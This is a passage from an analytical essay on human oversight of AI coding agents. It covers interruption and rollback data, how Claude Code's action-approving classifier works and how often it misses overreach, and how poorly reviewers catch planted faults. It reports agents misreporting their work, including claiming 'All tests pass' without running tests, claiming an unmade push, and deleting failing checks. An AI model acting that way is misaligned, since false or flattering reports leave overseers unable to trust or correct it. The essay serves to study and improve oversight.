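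By the same method, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Anthropic couldn't link API calls into sessions, so this sample can't show whether anyone tried to interrupt an agent before an irreversible call.

### Less approving, more interrupting

A user who approves each action can object by refusing one, but once she turns on auto-approve, she has to interrupt instead. The change of setting therefore accounts for some rise in interruptions. If users had stopped watching, interruptions should have fallen as auto-approve spread, because someone away from the screen can't press Escape at the right moment.

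The shift to auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If users in each mode interrupted at a constant rate, and sessions in both modes had equally many turns, then raising the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% would increase the overall rate from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approve. A gap that wide is hard to believe, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same mode. Anthropic suggests that they may have better instincts for when to step in, or may give the agent harder tasks.

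An interruption rate is still a poor measure of attention. In the other 91% of turns, the user may have followed every step or not watched at all. Experienced users may also let turns run longer, so they could interrupt a larger share of turns but do so less often per hour of running time. For example, interrupting 5% of one-minute turns means stepping in every 20 minutes, while interrupting 9% of three-minute turns means stepping in every 33 minutes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

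Data from outside the company also show no decline in interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. Over much the same period, the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

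Users objected far more often after a turn ended than during it. In 45.7% of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. This fits the idea that people prefer to judge results, but the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so waiting usually took little patience. A correction after the turn also differs from a rollback, because it usually asks the agent to repair its work rather than undo it.

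The 45.7% is approximate because a language model sorted the messages, and its labels matched human labels in 79% of test cases. The developers were volunteers and early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

### What people interrupt for

Anthropic also used Claude to group 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table lists the common reasons Anthropic published and, for each, what a rollback at the end of the turn could have done instead.

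| Reason for interrupting | Share | What a later rollback could do |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Remove the faulty work, but not supply the information |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Remove surplus edits, but not return the lost time |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Nothing useful, since nothing had gone wrong |
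| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% | Undo that step if it only changed files |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Remove work done under the old requirements |

Rollback helps least with the most common reason for interrupting, because the agent still needs the information after a restore. None of the five reasons is mainly about preventing damage, which is the part of interruption that rollback could replace, though some of the corrections may have had that purpose. The listed reasons cover only 68% of the interruptions, and fear of damage could account for some of the rest.

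Baumann and colleagues found another group of interruptions that checkpoints can't replace. Of the last tool calls in interrupted turns, 14.7% were the one an agent makes when it has finished a plan and is about to start work, compared with 0.1% of all tool calls. Users were redirecting the agent before it had changed any code, so there was nothing to restore. Some of them may have been rejecting a plan that the program had asked them to approve, which would be closer to answering an approval request than to interrupting.

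People seem to read plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. A plan shows whether the agent has understood the task, and a developer can judge that more easily than the safety of a long shell command.

### Ten days apart

The figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic launched checkpoints in Claude Code on 29 September. Nearly everyone in the data therefore had checkpoints almost from the start, so there is no comparable group without them. These users still interrupted more as they gained experience, but they might have interrupted even more, or just as much, without checkpoints.

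Experience also coincides with other differences. Someone who signed up on 20 September and reached 750 sessions by the study's publication averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that heavily probably differed from casual users from the start. Their later sessions also took place months after their first, with newer models and a changed product.

One result is consistent with the substitution claim. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. This doesn't contradict the rise among customers, because the staff figure counts interventions per session and the customer figure counts interrupted turns.

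Checkpoints launched during this period, but two averages can't show whether the decline began then. The same release made a new model, Sonnet 4.5, the default. It also added a VS Code extension that Anthropic said would show the agent's changes in real time, which could make interrupting easier. Anthropic promoted subagents and background tasks alongside checkpoints.

Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, according to Anthropic. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, whether or not users can undo the mistakes. That seems the simplest explanation for the drop, although checkpoints may have contributed.

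### Classifiers that approve actions

Users can also stop approving actions because software does it for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier in Claude Code works:

1. The program allows actions that only read, such as searching files, and file edits inside the project.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous.
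3. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check decides whether to block it.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the decision back to the user.

The first rule is a small example of substitution. Anthropic lets project edits through without approval because users can review them later with version control. Unlike Cline's recommended routine, Anthropic's rule doesn't extend this to shell commands.

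In tests on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Anthropic made the classifier the default on several plans in August 2026. To compare it with people, the company hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still missed 11%.

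These are a vendor's results for its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. They may have approved the command for that reason or because they were tired of being asked, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Cursor has a similar system. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. An interruption here means that the system stopped to ask the user, so the 7% isn't comparable to Anthropic's figure of 9% of turns, which counts turns where the user stopped the agent.

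The classifier probably explains little of the shift in Anthropic's February study, which describes manual approval as Claude Code's default. It matters more for later data, because users have no reason to interrupt a bad command that the classifier has already blocked. A fall in interruptions after August 2026 might therefore have nothing to do with checkpoints.

Classifiers and checkpoints can also fail on the same action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had asked for and Claude Code's classifier allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. The other prepared a database change but dropped three tables. Claude Code's checkpoints probably wouldn't reverse the damage in either case, since shell commands caused it. The paper's proposed system first ran both commands in a sandbox, examined what they changed, and blocked them.

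### How often people restore checkpoints

There appears to be no public figure for how often users restore a checkpoint. Neither Anthropic's autonomy study nor the SWE-chat paper counts restores. The logging tool behind SWE-chat recorded more than 54,000 "checkpoints", but these are session records linked to commits, not restores.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) comes closest. It describes OpenDev, an agent that can undo the last 50 file operations, and reports that users "rarely need to undo operations older than the last dozen or so". It gives no numbers, and the remark is about how far back users go, not how often they undo. Experiments with checkpoints do count restores, but in *RippleCP* (2026), for example, the researchers' software, not users, performed the restores to test agents.

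Developers discard a lot of agents' work. In the sessions where Baumann and colleagues could match code to commits, developers left out about 30% of the agents' code when they committed. They may have restored a checkpoint, used Git or deleted the code by hand, but the figures don't show which.

Even an exact count of restores would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that agents rarely fail, that users don't know about the feature, or that they find it easier to ask for a repair. A maker could learn more by recording what users do after they reject a turn and whether those who often restore also interrupt less.

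### The survey in which 79% had reversed an agent

Wu and colleagues begin their study of rollback by citing a survey in which, as they put it, 79% of respondents had reversed an agent action. Kore.ai, which sells software for building and governing agents, commissioned the survey. In May 2026, the research firm Propeller Insights questioned 408 people in the United States, mostly technology managers and executives.

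Kore.ai defines its 79% figure in two ways. In its press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), it is the share of respondents who have had to reverse an action taken by an agent. In *The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026), it is the share of "consequential autonomous actions" that needed manual reversal. If 100 companies each let agents take 50 such actions, and 79 of the companies each reverse one, then 79% of the companies have reversed an action, but only 1.6% of the actions have been reversed.

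The first reading is more likely because, according to the report's small print, its percentages are shares of respondents. It is still unclear who answered the question. If only the 82% whose agents had taken consequential actions answered it, the share of all respondents would be about 65%.

Other details are also inconsistent. The press release describes companies with 2,000 or more employees, but the report gives a range of 1,001 to 5,000. The stated margin of error is at most 3 percentage points, although a simple random sample of 408 people has a maximum margin of nearly 5.

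The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that many large companies have had to reverse something an agent did, but poor evidence of how often. Kore.ai also asked about manual reversals, not the use of checkpoints. *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026) reports that 93.2% of these reversals were moderately or very costly. If that figure is even roughly right, these companies were not relying on a cheap way to undo what agents did.

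### Whether undo makes people careless

None of these figures shows whether people take more risks because they can undo an agent's changes. Experienced users turn on auto-approve more often, possibly out of carelessness, justified trust or impatience with permission requests. Neither Anthropic nor Baumann and colleagues compared similar users with and without checkpoints. The lack of such a comparison isn't evidence that undo leaves people's behaviour unchanged, and experiments in other fields may be relevant.

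Anthropic's test with dangerous commands could be adapted to find out. Half the testers would learn at the start that they could rewind the agent's file edits, and the other half wouldn't have that feature. Everyone would then see the same dangerous command, whose effects rewinding couldn't reverse. If the testers with undo approved it more often, having undo would have made them more confident even about actions they couldn't reverse.

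With 1,053 people split evenly, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 13.6% to 8%, but it could easily miss a smaller one. The testers would need a personal stake, such as a bonus they would lose if the project were damaged. A second version could let them watch the agent work and record how soon they looked away.

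## Judging an agent's work after it has finished

A user who doesn't watch the agent work can rely only on the final review to decide whether to roll back. The examples in the cost model assume that this review catches 80% of errors. In studies where people reviewed agents' work, they caught a far smaller share of the errors that had no obvious symptom.

### What the reviewer sees

At the end of a turn, a coding agent usually leaves four records.

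| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | Deleted checks, edits to the wrong file, careless code | Effects outside the files, work the agent should have done but didn't |
| Test results | Faults that a test covers | Faults that no test covers |
| The agent's summary | What the agent was trying to do, problems it admits to | Whatever it omits or gets wrong |
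| Action log | Every tool call | What a command did internally, whether the user wanted the result |

In the opening example, the changed lines would show that the agent had deleted the failing checks. None of the four records would clearly show the two emails, because the log would record only that the agent had run the tests.

An agent's closing message is the quickest record to read, but it covers little of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the agents' action logs in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of developers' logs that also supplied figures on interruptions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message mentioned about one action in eleven.

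A message that listed every action would be as long as the log, so some omission is reasonable. False claims are a bigger problem. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. In another it said it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push. The study has no reliable figure for how often agents make false claims.

It did find that when an agent departed from its plan, its closing message tended to resemble the plan more than the work. A reviewer who relies on the message is therefore most likely to be misled about a run that didn't go as planned. She also can't treat an incomplete message as a warning, because messages were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

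### How many errors reviewers catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 planted faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs.

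In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often what they did couldn't have exposed the fault. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

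The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the rate.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could judge a web-browsing agent's finished answers. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. With the usual display of steps and screenshots, they judged 73% correctly and took just under four minutes per answer. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions with links to the evidence, raised accuracy to 77% and cut the time by about 12 seconds per answer.

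The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The display ticked requirements based on the agent's own account, so it also ticked any that the agent mistakenly reported as met.

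An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people accept wrong answers partly because a sensible series of steps can hide one bad step. Participants often said the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements, though the size of that gap is uncertain because the tasks differed between displays.

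### A company that doubled its output

In a laboratory, the reviewer has a few results to judge and time set aside to judge them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

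The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
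| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

About half of pull requests received a human approval without comment, both before and after. Reviewers were later giving twice as many of these silent approvals per month as before, while the number of reviews they left with comments stayed level. Some silent approvals may still have followed a careful reading.

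Other companies show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests made with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their author.

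### Why a flat revert rate is hard to interpret

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if reviewers were letting bad code through. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes also did not open disproportionately many bug fixes, relative to new features, in the following 7 or 14 days. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

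A revert happens only if a change is faulty, someone notices, and the team chooses to reverse it instead of writing a fix. Call these shares d, n and u:

Revert rate = d × n × u

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they revert half of those they notice, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of the faults, but still revert half of those they notice, the revert rate stays at 1% while unnoticed faults rise from 2 to 6 per hundred changes. If the company also goes from merging 1,000 changes to merging 3,100, its unnoticed faults rise from 20 to 186.

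These numbers are invented, and the data are also consistent with steady quality. Many faults are discovered because something breaks, whether or not a reviewer read the code. Lenient review should lead to more reverts for these faults, but it didn't. This argument is weaker for faults that break nothing visible, such as a rounding error in an annual report.

By April 2026, AI use had increased bug-fix pull requests per developer an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new ones, and the researchers had no bug-tracking data to show which. The company could estimate d directly by having engineers closely examine random samples of merged changes from 2024 and 2026.

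### The detection window

An error that passes review may still be found later. The detection window is the period in which it must be found for a rollback to repair it without unacceptable loss or disruption.

Suppose an agent changes how an online shop rounds tax, and the reviewer approves the change on day 0. Snapshots are kept for 30 days. On day 10, a colleague builds a refund page around the new calculation. On day 20, another colleague starts sending order totals to an accounting system. On day 40, an accountant notices the rounding error.

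| Day the fault is found | Snapshot from before the fault | Result of restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Available | Loses five days of other work |
| 25 | Available | Also loses the refund page and the accounting link |
| 40 | Deleted | Impossible |

On day 40 the oldest snapshot dates from day 10 and already contains the fault. Git still has the old code, so the developer can revert that one change, but she then has to adapt the refund page. At 200 orders a day, 8,000 orders have the wrong tax, and about half of them are in the accounting system. Someone must recalculate the tax and send corrections.

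Rollback had effectively stopped being an option well before the snapshots expired. On day 25 the developer could still have restored everything, but few teams would throw away 25 days of each other's work to fix a rounding error, however long the snapshots were kept.

If faults take 20 days on average to notice, and each unnoticed fault has the same chance of being noticed on any day, 78% are noticed within the 30 days of snapshots, but only 39% within 10 days, before the first colleague builds on the change. A 14-day search for follow-up fixes, like the one at the company above, would miss half of them.

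### Final review against watching

Patil and colleagues argue that an agent's results are easier to judge than its proposed actions. The other argument for waiting until the agent has finished is that it saves attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a quarter of the software practitioners surveyed said their attention to agents was limited or had declined. One interviewee felt that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of using it.

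People who watch agents work aren't especially good at supervising them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents operating websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. They divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, which made the designs easier to miss. Supervision still improved results, but partly because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

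Reviewers can still get fatigued when they only check finished work, however, because a person who uses agents all day does one review after another. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught half of the planted faults (12 of 24) when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct result came between the failure and the planted fault, they caught 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the drop may be exaggerated. But the silent approvals at the company that doubled its output suggest the same problem on a larger scale.

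A watcher also picks up context that is hard to recover later. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people ran several tasks at once, including pricing family passes for the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two of the twelve participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back." *HANSEL* (2026) adds that a link in the agent's answer may not show the page as the agent saw it, for example because the filters the agent used are not applied.

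Waiting until the agents finish does the most harm when an early mistake shapes everything after it. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of failed multi-agent runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. So in about 63% of the failed runs, a person watching could have seen a usable warning, but would still have had to recognise it among everything else on the screen.

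No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors one group catches while watching faulty runs live with how many another group catches when reviewing the same runs afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' test of planned pauses comes close, but its main result was time saved.

In the cost model, final review of the illustrative code change costs about 20 if the reviewer catches 54% of errors, as with the web agent, and about 23 if the reviewer catches 39%. Watching the agent would cost 30 even with a perfect watcher, so reviewing at the end is still better. But ignoring the agent altogether costs 20, so a review this poor is hardly worth doing. The planted faults were hard to catch, and a reviewer who also sees obvious failures should catch a larger share of errors.

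In the database task, a rollback recovers only half of the loss, so a reviewer who catches 54% of errors does better than a watcher only if the watcher catches fewer than about 27%. The experiments don't show that watchers catch so few. Final review therefore beats watching when a rollback can fully restore the work, but watchers' fatigue doesn't justify preferring it when a rollback recovers much less.

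### Aids to review

Smaller batches give the reviewer less to read at a time and keep the agent from building on an early mistake. People check their own code in a similar way. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers without AI checked their work often and briefly, while those with AI checked later and for longer. But more batches mean more reviews, and a run of good results makes people careless. A sensible place to stop for review is just after a decision that much of the later work will depend on, such as the layout of a database.

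Automated tests help by exposing faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they help less if the agent writes and runs them unsupervised. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents nearly always checked their work, and that 93% of the errors their checks reported were real. Many errors still got through, and the agents fixed only about half of those they had correctly detected. The user should supply tests for the most important requirements and keep them where the agent can't edit them.

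A second model can review code that no human has time to read. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewing agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. The second result is more encouraging, because the original reviewers had missed those bugs. Neither figure covers bugs that nobody has found yet. A bug counted as caught if it appeared anywhere in the agent's top five comments, so a developer may have to read several irrelevant ones.

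If a human catches 39% of faults and a model independently catches 64%, together they catch 78%, which is close to the 80% assumed in the cost model. They probably tend to miss the same faults, so the real figure would be lower. If the human stops reading because the model has already looked, the total falls to 64%.

Models are less reliable at checking an agent's account of its own work. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims from closing messages with the logs by hand, they found support for 36%. A model from the same family as most of the agents found support for 67%. Asking an AI assistant to explain the code can also add work. According to *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), it increased the workload of understanding code, partly because readers had to compare the assistant's answers with their own understanding.

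Previews let people review an action before the agent takes it instead of afterward. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists them among the safeguards for high-impact actions. A preview of a database change could list the tables it will delete, and a list like that is much easier to judge than the command.

The list of calls to outside services, suggested earlier for agents that rewind on their own, would be useful after any run. It needn't be long, since only 0.3% of actions in the SWE-chat logs, or about one for every five sessions, matched patterns for commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. But those patterns wouldn't match an email. To catch one sent by a test, the product would have to record network traffic from the commands the agent runs as well as the agent's own tool calls.

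*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that makes the agent compare its results with recorded evidence before reporting to the user, for instance after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. This check might remove a false "All tests pass" from the report, but the agent is still judging its own evidence, so the user should see the list of calls to outside systems directly. If she reads within minutes that an email went to the wrong customer, she may be able to send a correction before the customer acts.
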